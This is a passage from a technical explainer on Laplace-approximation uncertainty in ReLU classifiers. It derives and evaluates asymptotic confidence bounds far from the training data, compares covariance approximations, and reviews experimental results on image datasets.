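In the outer region of a path δx, the features have the form $\varphi(\delta x) = \delta h + c$, where $h$ depends on the direction of $x$ and $c$ collects the biases. The mean logit grows like $\delta\,\mu^\top h$, and its standard deviation grows like $\delta\sqrt{h^\top \Sigma h}$. Both are proportional to δ, so δ cancels in the ratio:

$$\lim_{\delta \to \infty} |z(\delta x)| = \frac{|\mu^\top h|}{\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}\, h^\top \Sigma h}}$$

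As an example, take the toy network's features, $\max(0, x_1)$ and $\max(0, x_2)$, and give them a single logit with

$$\mu = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

Along the feature direction $(1, 0)$, the logit has mean 2δ and standard deviation 2δ.

| δ | Mean logit | Standard deviation | Confidence, point estimate | Confidence, averaged |
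|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.881 | 0.777 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 0.982 | 0.815 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 0.99995 | 0.829 |
| 10 | 20 | 20 | 0.999999998 | 0.831 |

The limit of $z$ is 1.596, so the averaged confidence approaches 0.83. Temperature scaling failed because it divides the logits by the same number everywhere. The probit formula also divides the logit by a temperature, but that temperature grows in proportion to δ.

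### The bound for the last layer

The limit depends on the direction $h$. To get one number that covers every direction, Kristiadi and colleagues combine two inequalities. The dot product $|\mu^\top h|$ is at most $\|\mu\|\,\|h\|$ (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), and the variance $h^\top \Sigma h$ is at least $\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)\,\|h\|^2$. The length of $h$ cancels, which leaves Theorem 2.4:

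$$\lim_{\delta \to \infty} \sigma(|z(\delta x)|) \le \sigma\left(\frac{\|\mu\|}{\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}\,\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)}}\right)$$

In the example, $\|\mu\| = 2$ and $\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma) = 0.5$, so the bound is $\sigma(4.51) = 0.99$. The highest actual limit in any direction is 0.83, which occurs along $(1, 0)$. The bound is loose because it combines the fastest growth of the mean logit, which occurs along $(1, 0)$, with the slowest growth of the variance, which occurs along $(0, 1)$. Along $(0, 1)$, the mean logit is zero and the confidence is one half.

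A sharper bound follows from applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality after rescaling the features by Σ. The highest limit over all feature directions is exactly

$$\sigma\left(\sqrt{\frac{8}{\pi}\,\mu^\top \Sigma^{-1} \mu}\right)$$

which is 0.83 here. The two bounds agree only when μ points along the direction of least variance.

Although the theorem is about a limit, the same two inequalities hold for any feature vector $\varphi$, and the extra 1 under the square root only makes $z$ smaller. Both bounds are therefore ceilings on the averaged confidence for every input at every distance. (If the output layer has a bias, one can treat it as the weight of an extra feature that always equals 1.)

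Like the ceiling from layer normalisation, these bounds also apply to familiar inputs, so they cannot show that the network is less confident on far-away inputs. To show that, a tester has to compute or sample the limit in the directions that matter.

### The bound for all layers

When every weight is uncertain, the logit is no longer linear in the weights, because weights in different layers multiply each other. Kristiadi and colleagues replace the network with its tangent at the mean weights:

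$$f_\theta(x) \approx f_\mu(x) + d^\top(\theta - \mu)$$

where $d$ is the gradient of the logit with respect to the weights at μ. The logit then has mean $f_\mu(x)$ and variance $d^\top \Sigma d$, and the probit formula applies as before.

In an outer region, the logit at $\delta x$ is $\delta u^\top x$ plus a constant, where $u$ is the slope. Its gradient with respect to the weights is $\delta J^\top x$ plus a constant, where $J$ is the parameter Jacobian from the first section. For large δ, the variance is therefore close to $\delta^2\, x^\top J \Sigma J^\top x$, which is at least $\delta^2 \lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)\, s_{\min}(J)^2\, \|x\|^2$, where $s_{\min}$ denotes the smallest singular value. The rest of the proof is the same as before and gives Theorem 2.3:

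$$\lim_{\delta \to \infty} \sigma(|z(\delta x)|) \le \sigma\left(\frac{\|u\|}{s_{\min}(J)\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}\,\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)}}\right)$$

The theorem requires at least as many weights as input coordinates. With fewer, $J^\top$ would map some input direction to zero, and uncertainty about the weights would not affect the logit along that direction. Even with enough weights, $s_{\min}(J)$ can be zero, which makes the bound a trivial 1. Each outer region has its own $u$ and $J$, and so its own bound; the next section evaluates them along with Σ.

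### Finite distances need a network without biases

The second half of both theorems states that the confidence stays at or below its limit from some finite δ onwards, provided that the network has no biases. Without biases, scaling the input by δ multiplies the mean logit by δ and its variance by δ²:

$$|z(\delta x)| = \frac{\delta\,|m|}{\sqrt{1 + \frac{\pi}{8}\,\delta^2 v}} = \frac{|m|}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{\delta^2} + \frac{\pi}{8}\, v}}$$

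where $m$ and $v$ are the mean and variance at $x$. The term $1/\delta^2$ shrinks as δ grows, so the confidence rises towards its limit and never exceeds it.

The theorems do not specify the starting point, but in a ReLU network without biases it can be any positive δ, because scaling the input scales every hidden value by the same factor and no unit switches on or off along the path. Measuring a confidence above the limit at δ = 50 would therefore contradict the theorem.

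Unfortunately, the result also implies that moving a familiar input farther from the origin in the same direction can only raise such a network's confidence. Confidence can be lower far away only in other directions, where the variance is larger relative to the mean.

Biases remove both this restriction and the finite-distance guarantee. Suppose μ and Σ are as in the example, and the features along some path are $(\delta + 3, 2\delta)$, where the 3 comes from a bias. The confidence is 0.824 at δ = 1 and 0.802 at δ = 10, and it falls towards a limit of 0.786. An engineer wants confidence to fall with distance, but here it is above its limit at every finite distance, so only the ceilings that hold for every input still apply there.

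### The limit as a share of votes

The exact average also has a simple limit. Consider one draw $w$ from the Gaussian. Along the path, its logit is $\delta\, w^\top h$ plus a constant, so its sigmoid tends to 1 if $w^\top h$ is positive and to 0 if it is negative. Far away, every draw is in effect a vote for one class, and the averaged probability tends to the share of draws that vote for class 1:

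$$P(w^\top h > 0) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu^\top h}{\sqrt{h^\top \Sigma h}}\right)$$

In the example, the slope $w^\top h$ has mean 2 and standard deviation 2, so the logit rises along this path for about 84% of the plausible weight settings ($\Phi(1) = 0.84$) and falls for the rest. The probit approximation gave 0.83.

If $t$ is the mean slope divided by its standard deviation, the exact limit is $\Phi(t)$ and the approximate limit is $\sigma(1.596\,t)$. The derivation replaced the first curve with the second, so the limits differ by at most 0.018. The exact limit is higher for positive $t$, and the difference can matter close to 1. At $t = 4$, the approximation gives 0.998 and the exact average gives 0.99997, so a system with a rejection threshold of 0.999 would reject the input using the approximation but accept it using the exact average. For averages computed by sampling weights, the bound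 in Theorem 2.4 therefore becomes $\Phi(\|\mu\| / \sqrt{\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)})$, which in the example is 0.998 instead of 0.99.

For the all-layer version, the tangent adds a second error, which does not fade with distance. For example, let the network be $v \max(0, wx)$ with a positive input $x$, where $v$ and $w$ are independent with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. The tangent's slope has mean 1 and variance 2, so the predicted probability of class 1 tends to $\Phi(1/\sqrt{2}) = 0.76$ as $x$ grows. In the real network, both weights are positive in 71% of draws, and the probability tends to 1. In another 16%, $w$ is negative, so the hidden unit is off and the probability stays at one half. In the remaining 13%, only $v$ is negative and the probability tends to 0. The average over all draws therefore tends to 0.79.

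Theorems 2.3 and 2.4 cover only two classes, and Kristiadi and colleagues write that extending the analysis to more is not straightforward. The vote argument extends to more classes, at least for a Gaussian over the last layer. With K classes, each draw of the weights gives a probability that tends to 1 for the class with the steepest logit, so the confidence tends to the share of draws in which the most frequent such class has the steepest logit. If Σ has no zero eigenvalue and the features keep growing, every class has the steepest logit in some draws, so this share is below 1. There is no longer a simple formula for the share, so a tester has to estimate it by drawing weights.

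### Finite ensembles and dropout

A deployed system that samples weights uses a limited number of draws. Far from the training data, its confidence in a class tends to the fraction of those draws that predict that class. Suppose each draw has a 99% chance of predicting class 1. Twenty draws all predict class 1 with probability $0.99^{20} = 0.82$, and a hundred all do with probability 0.37. Whenever all the draws predict the same class, the confidence tends to 1. A bound on the average over the Gaussian therefore doesn't strictly carry over to a system that samples from it.

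The confidence of an ensemble of separately trained networks also tends to a vote share, as the second section showed, but without a Gaussian distribution over the weights, there is no guarantee that any member will disagree with the others.

The theorem of Ulmer and Cinà on ensembles also covers Monte Carlo dropout, which averages predictions made with different random sets of hidden units switched off. *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) restates the result for both methods. Dropout can produce particularly little disagreement between draws. Suppose a logit is the sum of 20 growing features, each with weight 1, and dropout removes each with probability one half. Every draw that keeps at least one feature predicts class 1, and only about one draw in a million removes them all, so the averaged confidence approaches 0.9999995. Dropout in the last layer can delete a feature's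 contribution, whereas a Gaussian over the weights can also reverse its sign.

Ulmer and Cinà plotted the uncertainty of several methods on a synthetic data set of two interlocking crescents. Dropout and an ordinary ensemble had large open areas of constant uncertainty that stretched beyond the data. An anchored ensemble, whose training encourages its members to differ, had less of this. They suspected that the constant level depends on how much the members disagree. This is true of confidence wherever each member becomes certain of one class, because the ensemble's confidence there equals the share of members that chose the winning class.

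Other uncertainty measures don't help when the members agree. Mutual information, for example, is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the members' predictions. Once each member is certain, the second term is zero, so the measure equals the entropy of the votes. This is 0.67 nats for a three-to-two split and zero for a unanimous vote, so when the members all agree on a far-away input, the measure gives no sign that the input is unfamiliar.

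Ulmer and Cinà conclude that these methods can't reliably detect out-of-distribution inputs, because their uncertainty converges to a fixed value. Kristiadi and colleagues also prove convergence to a fixed value, but present it as a remedy. The theorems are compatible, because a two-class confidence that settles at 0.55 will trigger almost any fallback, while one that settles at 0.99 may trigger none. Unlike an ordinary ensemble, a Gaussian posterior lets an engineer lower the fixed value by widening Σ, though this also lowers confidence on familiar inputs.

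### The 2020 experiments with two classes

Kristiadi and colleagues obtained their Gaussians with the Laplace approximation, which uses the trained weights as the mean and the inverse curvature of the training loss as the covariance. The method needs no retraining, but it requires choosing a prior variance, which sets how uncertain each weight was before training. A larger prior variance lowers confidence on every input, including familiar ones, so Kristiadi and colleagues picked the value that best combined high confidence on held-out familiar images with low confidence on uniform noise.

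The two-class tests used the two most easily confused classes from each image collection and treated only the last layer's weights as uncertain. The unfamiliar inputs were 2,000 images of uniform noise, scaled by δ = 100. The table shows the mean maximum confidence, which can't fall below 50% with two classes.

| Training images | Familiar, ordinary | Familiar, last-layer Laplace | Noise, ordinary | Noise, last-layer Laplace |
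|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.9% | 79.4% | 100.0% | 67.5% |
| SVHN | 99.4% | 80.7% | 98.8% | 51.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 96.3% | 76.4% | 98.9% | 50.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 94.5% | 66.7% | 100.0% | 53.5% |

On CIFAR-10, the AUROC rose from 11.3%, far below chance, to 99.5%. Temperature scaling left the confidence on the scaled noise at 97.6%. The test somewhat favours the method, though, because the prior variance was tuned on unscaled noise of the same kind.

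The averaging also greatly lowered confidence on familiar CIFAR-10 images, though the predicted classes stayed the same. Because confidence averaged 76.4% and had a minimum of 50%, at least 41% of these images must have had a confidence below 95%. A system with a 95% threshold would send all of those images to the fallback.

### More classes, and the failure on MNIST

The theorems don't cover the tests with all the classes. In these tests, Kristiadi and colleagues scaled the noise by δ = 2,000 and compared three Laplace approximations. One covered only the last layer. The other two covered all layers, one with a separate variance for each weight (diagonal) and the other with correlations between weights in the same layer (Kronecker-factored). The table gives the mean maximum confidence on the scaled noise.

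| Training images | Ordinary | Last layer | All layers, diagonal | All layers, Kronecker-factored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100.0% | 99.9% | 84.9% | 55.6% |
| SVHN | 98.7% | 27.5% | 60.8% | 62.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 98.7% | 17.4% | 60.7% | 61.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.5% | 5.9% | 41.5% | 37.1% |

The last-layer method averaged over 100 draws of the weights. If each draw picked one of ten classes at random, the most common class would still be picked about 15 times on average, so the 17.4% confidence on inputs far from the CIFAR-10 training data is close to an even split. Confidence on familiar CIFAR-10 images fell only from 97.1% to 92.8%, a much smaller drop than with two classes.

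On MNIST, the last-layer method failed almost completely. Its confidence on the noise stayed at 99.9% and its AUROC was 9.6%, so nearly all the draws must have voted for the same class. This is consistent with the vote argument, which only shows that the share of draws voting for one class is below 1.

Kristiadi and colleagues suggest that the eigenvalues of the covariance may have been too small, because of the architecture or the training procedure. Their other results fit the idea that training matters. When they applied the last-layer method to an MNIST network trained with outlier exposure, confidence on the scaled noise fell from 99.9% to 66.0%. On a network trained with ACET, it stayed at 100.0%. Deep kernel learning, which trains a Gaussian process last layer jointly with the rest of the network, had 58.6% confidence on MNIST noise. An engineer can't assume from the CIFAR results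 that the same method will work on another network.

The last-layer method is fast enough to try. It took 1.7 seconds to predict the CIFAR-10 test set, compared with 1.2 seconds for the ordinary network and 151 seconds for the Kronecker-factored method. Fitting the last-layer covariance took 23 seconds.

Averaging helped much less on inputs inside the pixel range. Kristiadi and colleagues altered noise images by up to 0.3 per pixel to maximise the ordinary network's confidence, while keeping them valid images. The last-layer method's average confidence on these images was at least 97.6% for all four collections, although the attack had not targeted the averaged prediction. For the CIFAR-10 network tested on house numbers, averaging lowered the mean confidence from 62.5% to 45.9% but barely changed the ranking, with an AUROC of 96.4% compared with 95.8%.

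### Changes that do not reach the last layer

The last-layer variance $\varphi^\top \Sigma \varphi$ depends on the input only through its features. If the features stop growing along a path, the variance stops growing too, and the confidence stops changing. With μ and Σ from the example, features that converge to $(3, 0)$ give a confidence of 0.82 however far the input moves.

*CLAPS* (2025), which uses last-layer Laplace uncertainty to set the width of prediction intervals in regression, tests this weakness on synthetic data. One group of unfamiliar inputs was far from the training data in both input space and feature space. In a second group, the inputs and the average correct answers changed greatly, but the features stayed about as close to the training features as those of familiar inputs. The prediction errors changed substantially there, while the last-layer correction remained modest.

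A Gaussian over the weights of all layers can reflect some of these changes, because the derivative of the logit with respect to a first-layer weight contains the input. But this derivative is zero whenever the hidden unit that weight feeds into is off, so the Gaussian doesn't help where every first-layer unit is off.

Given the MNIST result, Gillis and Trappenberg's 2026 survey goes too far in crediting the 2020 work with fixing ReLU overconfidence far from the data. The survey still rates deep ensembles as the gold standard for uncertainty overall. In the infinite-feature paper, Kristiadi and colleagues write that the bound can be loose and that networks with a Gaussian posterior can still be overconfident far away. They attribute this to the variance growing only with δ², which means the standard deviation grows no faster than the mean logit. They add variance that grows with δ³ to bring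 the limiting confidence down to 1/K.

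## Computing the bound: Jacobian, singular values and covariance

For a two-class ReLU network with a Gaussian over all its weights, Theorem 2.3 limits the asymptotic confidence to

$$\sigma\left(\frac{\|u\|}{s_{\min}(J)\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}\,\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)}}\right)$$

To evaluate this on a trained network, an engineer needs three numbers for each outer region: the length of the slope $u$, the smallest singular value of the parameter Jacobian $J$, and the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance Σ. Uncertainty about the weights only reaches the logit through $J$, so the last two numbers enter as a product. If either is zero, the bound is a trivial 1. A bound of 0.95 requires the fraction to be at most $\log 19 = 2.94$, which means

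$$\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)} \ge 0.54\, \frac{\|u\|}{s_{\min}(J)}$$

The left-hand side is the standard deviation of the weights in the direction where they are least uncertain.

### The Jacobian of one hidden layer

Take a network with one hidden layer, where unit $i$ has the weight vector $w_i$ and the output weight $v_i$. In an outer region, a fixed set of units stays on, and the slope of the logit is the sum of $v_i w_i$ over those units. Raising $v_i$ by a small amount moves $u$ by that amount times $w_i$. Raising one coordinate of $w_i$ moves the same coordinate of $u$ by that amount times $v_i$. So $J$ has a column $w_i$ for every active output weight and a block $v_i I$ for every active hidden unit. The columns for biases and inactive units are zero. Multiplying $J$ by its transpose gives

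$$JJ^\top = W^\top W + \Big(\sum_i v_i^2\Big) I$$

where the rows of $W$ are the active weight vectors and the sum runs over the active units. The eigenvalues of this matrix are the squares of the singular values of $J$.

The second term adds the same amount to every eigenvalue, so $s_{\min}(J)$ is at least the length of the vector of active output weights. If there are fewer active units than input coordinates, $W^\top W$ has a zero eigenvalue, so $s_{\min}(J)$ equals that length.

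As an example, let two hidden units have the weights $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$ and the output weights 1 and −1. Give each of the six weights an independent variance of 0.1, so that $\Sigma = 0.1\,I$. Where both units are on, the slope is $u = (1,0) - (1,1) = (0,-1)$ and

$$JJ^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + 2I = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues are 4.62 and 2.38, so $s_{\min}(J) = 1.54$. The fraction in the theorem is $1/(1.54 \times 0.198) = 3.27$, and the bound is 0.963.

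### The limit along one path

For a single path, there is no need for singular values. The proof of Theorem 2.3 passes through the exact limit under the tangent and probit approximations:

$$\lim_{\delta \to \infty} |z(\delta x)| = \frac{|u^\top x|}{\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}\, (J^\top x)^\top \Sigma\, (J^\top x)}}$$

The vector $J^\top x$ is the gradient of $u^\top x$ with respect to the weights, so automatic differentiation can compute it in one backward pass. For $x = (1,1)$, its entries are 1 and 2 for the output weights, 1 and 1 for the first hidden unit, and −1 and −1 for the second. Their squares add up to 9, so the variance grows like $0.9\,\delta^2$. The mean logit falls linearly with $\delta$, which gives a limiting confidence of 0.843, well below the bound of 0.963.

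### A sharper bound for all directions

Like the last-layer bound, Theorem 2.3 is loose because it combines the fastest growth of the mean logit with the slowest growth of the variance. Kristiadi and colleagues stop there, but the argument that sharpened the last-layer bound works here too. Let $M = J\Sigma J^\top$, and suppose it is invertible. Then

$$|u^\top x| = |(M^{-1/2}u)^\top (M^{1/2}x)| \le \sqrt{u^\top M^{-1} u}\,\sqrt{x^\top M x}$$

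by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Dividing by the standard deviation gives a bound that holds for every $x$:

$$\sigma\left(\sqrt{\frac{8}{\pi}\, u^\top (J\Sigma J^\top)^{-1} u}\right)$$

In the example, $u^\top M^{-1} u = 3.64$ and the bound is 0.954. This number is a calculation made here, not a published result.

The sharper bound is exact if the path can run in the direction $M^{-1}u$, which here is $(1,-4)$ or its opposite. But both units are on only where $x_1 > 0$ and $x_1 + x_2 > 0$, and neither direction lies in that region. The highest limit that any path in the region can approach is 0.949, near the edge at $(0, 1)$. The same calculation for all four outer regions gives:

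| Active units | Slope $u$ | $s_{\min}(J)$ | Theorem 2.3 | Sharper bound | Highest limit in the region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | (0, −1) | 1.54 | 0.963 | 0.954 | 0.949 |
| First only | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.994 | 0.973 | 0.949 |
| Second only | (−1, −1) | 1 | 0.9992 | 0.984 | 0.973 |
| Neither | (0, 0) | 0 | Undefined | Undefined | 0.5 |

A guarantee for the whole network has to use the worst region, so the first row's 0.963 is not enough. The last row has confidence one half only because this network has no biases. With an output bias of 4 whose variance is also 0.1, the confidence in that row would be 0.98 at every distance.

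### Deeper networks

Listing every outer region is impossible for a large network. In a fully connected network, though, the Jacobian has a simple enough form to give one bound for all of them. For each layer $l$, let $A_l$ hold the derivatives of its incoming features with respect to the input, and let $b_l$ hold the derivatives of the logit with respect to the values that the layer computes before its ReLU. The same differentiation as before gives

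$$JJ^\top = \sum_l \|b_l\|^2 A_l^\top A_l$$

For the first layer, $A_1$ is the identity, so $s_{\min}(J)$ is at least $\|b_1\|$, which a single backward pass can compute. The chain rule also gives $u = W_1^\top b_1$, where $W_1$ is the first weight matrix. The ratio $\|u\|/s_{\min}(J)$ is therefore at most the largest singular value of $W_1$. Wherever the slope is not zero, this gives

$$\lim_{\delta \to \infty} \sigma(|z(\delta x)|) \le \sigma\left(\frac{s_{\max}(W_1)}{\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}\,\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)}}\right)$$

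For the example network, the largest singular value is 1.62 and the bound is 0.9997. This bound is weaker than the worst row of the table, but it can be computed without listing the regions.

According to the formula, lowering this bound to 0.95 would require the weights to have a standard deviation of at least 0.54 times $s_{\max}(W_1)$ in every direction, including those that the training data determine best. Noise that large would obscure most of what the first layer has learned.

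Convolutional layers share weights between positions, so the shortcut does not apply to them and the tester has to compute $JJ^\top$ numerically. With 11 million weights and 3,072 input values, $J$ would take 135 gigabytes in single precision, but $JJ^\top$ is 3,072 by 3,072 and takes 38 megabytes. Computing each column of $JJ^\top$ takes one backward pass to find $J^\top x$ and one forward derivative to multiply the result by $J$.

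A full eigenvalue decomposition of this small matrix is safer than an iterative estimate. Methods such as Lanczos, which repeatedly multiply a matrix by vectors, approach the smallest eigenvalue from above. If the tester stops early, the estimate of $s_{\min}(J)$ is too large and the claimed bound is too low.

### Getting Σ from the curvature of the loss

The Laplace approximation supplies the covariance. It starts from a prior in which each weight has mean zero and variance $\sigma_0^2$. The negative logarithm of the posterior is then the training loss plus $\|\theta\|^2/(2\sigma_0^2)$, up to a constant. As Weber, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025), in *laplax Laplace Approximations with JAX*, explain, expanding this function to second order around the trained weights μ removes the first-order term, because μ is a minimum. What remains is

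$$\frac{1}{2}(\theta - \mu)^\top \left(H + \frac{1}{\sigma_0^2} I\right)(\theta - \mu)$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Exponentiating the negative of this expression gives a Gaussian with covariance

$$\Sigma = \left(H + \frac{1}{\sigma_0^2} I\right)^{-1}, \qquad \lambda_{\min}(\Sigma) = \frac{1}{\frac{1}{\sigma_0^2} + \lambda_{\max}(H)}$$

The smallest eigenvalue of Σ therefore corresponds to the direction in which the loss curves most sharply. The data constrain the weights most tightly in that direction, and the bound treats the uncertainty in every direction as equally small.

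In practice, training rarely stops at an exact minimum, so $H$ can have negative eigenvalues and Σ may not be a valid covariance. Most implementations replace $H$ with the generalised Gauss–Newton matrix, which cannot have negative eigenvalues. For two classes it is

$$H = \sum_{n=1}^{N} p_n(1-p_n)\, g_n g_n^\top$$

where $p_n$ is the probability of class 1 for training example $n$ and $g_n$ is the gradient of its logit with respect to the weights.

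For the last layer alone, $g_n$ is the feature vector. Ten thousand examples with probability 0.99 and the same feature vector of length one give $\lambda_{\max}(H) = 99$, or roughly 100. With $\sigma_0^2 = 1$, the smallest eigenvalue of Σ is then about 0.0099. If the weight vector has length 2, Theorem 2.4 gives a bound of $\sigma(32)$, which is about $10^{-14}$ below 1.

The matrix $H$ is a sum over the training set, but software often returns an average. Kristiadi and colleagues multiply the averaged curvature by the number of examples before inverting it. With 50,000 examples, skipping this step would make a true $\lambda_{\max}(H)$ of 100 appear as 0.002, and the bound in the last example would come out at 0.96. This mistake is the first thing to check for when a bound is unexpectedly low.

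The sharper last-layer bound needs no matrix inversion at all, because $\mu^\top \Sigma^{-1} \mu = \mu^\top H \mu + \|\mu\|^2/\sigma_0^2$. Since $\mu^\top g_n$ is the training logit $f_n$, the bound becomes

$$\sigma\left(\sqrt{\frac{8}{\pi}\left(\sum_{n=1}^N p_n(1-p_n) f_n^2 + \frac{\|\mu\|^2}{\sigma_0^2}\right)}\right)$$

With 10,000 examples, $\|\mu\| = 2$ and $\sigma_0^2 = 1$, training logits of ±5 give a bound indistinguishable from 1, logits of ±10 give 0.99999, and logits of ±15 give 0.97. Oddly, the bound falls as the network becomes more certain of its training data, because $p_n(1-p_n)$ shrinks much faster than $f_n^2$ grows. Under the Laplace approximation, a flat loss implies that many other weights would do equally well, even if the loss is flat only because the probabilities have levelled off near 0 and 1.

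### What a larger prior variance can achieve

Proposition 2.5 of Kristiadi and colleagues gives an upper bound on the confidence at $x$ as the prior variance $\sigma_0^2$ goes to infinity. As printed, it is

$$\sigma\left(\frac{|f_\mu(x)|}{1 + \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}\,\lambda_{\max}(H)\,\|Jx\|^2}}\right)$$

This doesn't match the proof, which finds that $\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)$ tends to $1/\lambda_{\max}(H)$. To derive the limit afresh, let $d$ be the gradient of the logit at $x$ with respect to the weights. The variance $d^\top \Sigma d$ is at least $\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)\|d\|^2$, which tends to $\|d\|^2/\lambda_{\max}(H)$. Putting this into the probit formula gives

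$$\lim_{\sigma_0^2 \to \infty} \sigma(|z(x)|) \le \sigma\left(\frac{|f_\mu(x)|}{\sqrt{1 + \frac{\pi}{8}\,\frac{\|d\|^2}{\lambda_{\max}(H)}}}\right)$$

So $\lambda_{\max}(H)$ should be in the denominator of the variance, and the 1 should be under the square root. For a last layer with a single weight of 1.5, a feature of 2 and a curvature of 100, the logit is 3. As the prior variance grows, the variance of the logit tends to 0.04 and the confidence to 0.95, but the printed formula gives an upper bound of 0.56 on the confidence. Proposition A.4, the last-layer version, has the same error.

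The corrected limit also shows what tuning the prior cannot do. For inputs far away, even an infinite prior variance leaves the all-layer bound at

$$\sigma\left(\frac{\|u\|\sqrt{\lambda_{\max}(H)}}{s_{\min}(J)\sqrt{\pi/8}}\right)$$

If the example network had a curvature of 100 in its sharpest direction, this would be 0.99997 in the region where both units are on.

The actual confidence can fall much further. In a direction where $H$ is zero, the variance is $\sigma_0^2$, so if the gradient $d$ has any component in such a direction, the confidence tends to one half as $\sigma_0^2$ increases without limit. A two-class network with more weights than training examples always has such directions, because each example adds at most one to the rank of the Gauss–Newton matrix.

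A last layer with two features shows both effects. Let the curvature be 100 for the first feature and zero for the second, and let $\mu = (2, 0)$. A familiar input has features $(2, 0.2)$, and a path leading far from the training data has feature direction $(1, 1)$.

| Prior variance $\sigma_0^2$ | Confidence, familiar input | Limit along the path | Theorem 2.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.981 | 0.99994 | 1.000 |
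| 1 | 0.981 | 0.960 | 1.000 |
| 10 | 0.976 | 0.733 | 1.000 |
| 100 | 0.923 | 0.579 | 1.000 |

The prior variance $\sigma_0^2$ has a large effect on this path, but the bound cannot capture it. The familiar input loses little confidence until $\sigma_0^2$ is large, because most of its features lie in the direction the data have fixed.

### Choosing the prior variance

The weight decay used in training implies a value of $\sigma_0^2$, but engineers usually tune it afterwards. Kristiadi and colleagues minimise the cross-entropy on held-out familiar images minus λ times the average entropy of the predictions on uniform noise, with λ = 0.25. (Their printed formula adds the entropy, although the text calls that term the negative entropy. Anyone who copied it literally would be rewarding confident predictions on noise.)

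An alternative is to maximise the marginal likelihood, which is the probability the model assigns to the training data, averaged over the prior. This requires no held-out images, but Kristiadi and colleagues reject tuning on familiar data alone because it leaves out inputs far from the training data.

In the 2020 experiments, the all-layer Gaussians lowered confidence on familiar images more than the last-layer version did. On MNIST, mean confidence fell from 99.2% to 98.4% with the last-layer method, 92.9% with the Kronecker-factored covariance and 84.5% with the diagonal one. On CIFAR-10, it was 92.8% with the last-layer method, 86.5% with the Kronecker-factored covariance and 88.4% with the diagonal one.

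Whether such a loss does harm depends on how overconfident the network was. The expected calibration error measures the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of predictions with similar confidence. Compared with the ordinary network, the diagonal covariance lowered this error from 13.1% to 6.9% on CIFAR-10 but raised it from 6.7% to 15.5% on MNIST.

Choosing a wide Σ without regard to the data doesn't work either. Kristiadi and colleagues also tried a last-layer covariance that was a multiple of the identity, tuned with the same objective. Confidence far from the data settled at a constant below 1, but predictions near the training data lost their structure.

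### Cheaper covariances and what they do to the bound

A full covariance has an entry for every pair of weights, so large networks need approximations. The table below compares the storage for a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, which has 262,144 weights.

| Form of Σ | Numbers to store | Smallest eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 69 billion | $1/(1/\sigma_0^2 + \lambda_{\max}(H))$ |
| Diagonal | 262,144 | $1/(1/\sigma_0^2 + \text{largest diagonal entry of } H)$ |
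| Kronecker-factored | 524,288 | Product of the smallest eigenvalues of the two factors |
| Low-rank curvature, 20 directions | 5.2 million | Same as full, if the sharpest direction is among the 20 |

A diagonal covariance can make the bound look better and the network worse. Suppose two last-layer weights have the curvature

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 50 & 49 \\ 49 & 50 \end{pmatrix}$$

with $\sigma_0^2 = 1$ and $\mu = (2, 1)$. The eigenvalues of $H$ are 99 and 1, so the smallest eigenvalue of the full covariance is 0.01. Discarding the off-diagonal entries of $H$ raises it to 0.0196, which lowers the fraction in Theorem 2.4 from 36 to 25. Yet along the feature direction $(1, -1)$, where the full covariance allows a lot of uncertainty, the limiting confidence rises from 0.83 to 0.9997. A smaller value of the bound is therefore no reason to prefer one covariance to another.

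The Kronecker-factored form describes a layer's curvature as the product of one matrix for its inputs and one for its outputs. Kristiadi and colleagues add a share of the prior to each factor before inverting it, which creates cross terms. Suppose each factor has one direction with curvature 10 and one with zero, and the prior variance is $\sigma_0^2 = 1$. A direction that is sharp in one factor and flat in the other has curvature $10 \times 0 = 0$, so its variance should be the prior's, 1. Their method instead gives $1/((10+1)(0+1))$, or about 0.09. This smaller variance can keep the network confident along a path far from the training data, even when the data provide no information about it.

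Low-rank methods err the other way. They keep the sharpest directions and treat the rest as flat, so the rest get the full prior variance. They preserve the eigenvalue that the bound depends on if the iteration has converged. Lanczos approaches the largest eigenvalue from below, so stopping it early again makes the bound too low.

For a last-layer Gaussian, the covariance over all the weights is zero outside the last layer. Theorem 2.3 then gives a bound of 1, so the engineer has to use Theorem 2.4 instead. With two classes, this means inverting a matrix as wide as the feature vector, which has 2,048 entries in ResNet-152, a common image network. With 1,000 classes, a full last-layer covariance would have about 4 trillion entries, so even a last-layer Gaussian needs Kronecker factors, which reduce this to about 5 million.

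Another choice of covariance is a projection matrix, which gives variance one to the weight directions that leave the training outputs unchanged to first order, and variance zero to the rest. Its smallest eigenvalue is zero, so both theorems give a vacuous bound of 1. The variance at a particular input can still be large. If all the training features point along $(1, 0)$ and $\mu = (2, 0)$, the limiting confidence in the feature direction $(1, 3)$ is 0.74. But in a network without biases, the confidence does tend to 1 as a training input is scaled up. Scaling the input by δ also scales its gradient by δ, so the projection still removes the gradient entirely and the variance stays zero at every distance.

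The methods also differ in prediction time. In the 2020 experiments, the diagonal method took 100 seconds on the CIFAR-10 test set, about two thirds of the Kronecker-factored method's time. Both are slow because they average over 20 sampled networks. Fitting took 23 seconds for the diagonal method and 78 seconds for the Kronecker-factored method. Weber and colleagues reduce memory use by computing only the curvature matrix's products with vectors, and storing the matrix only when a method requires it.

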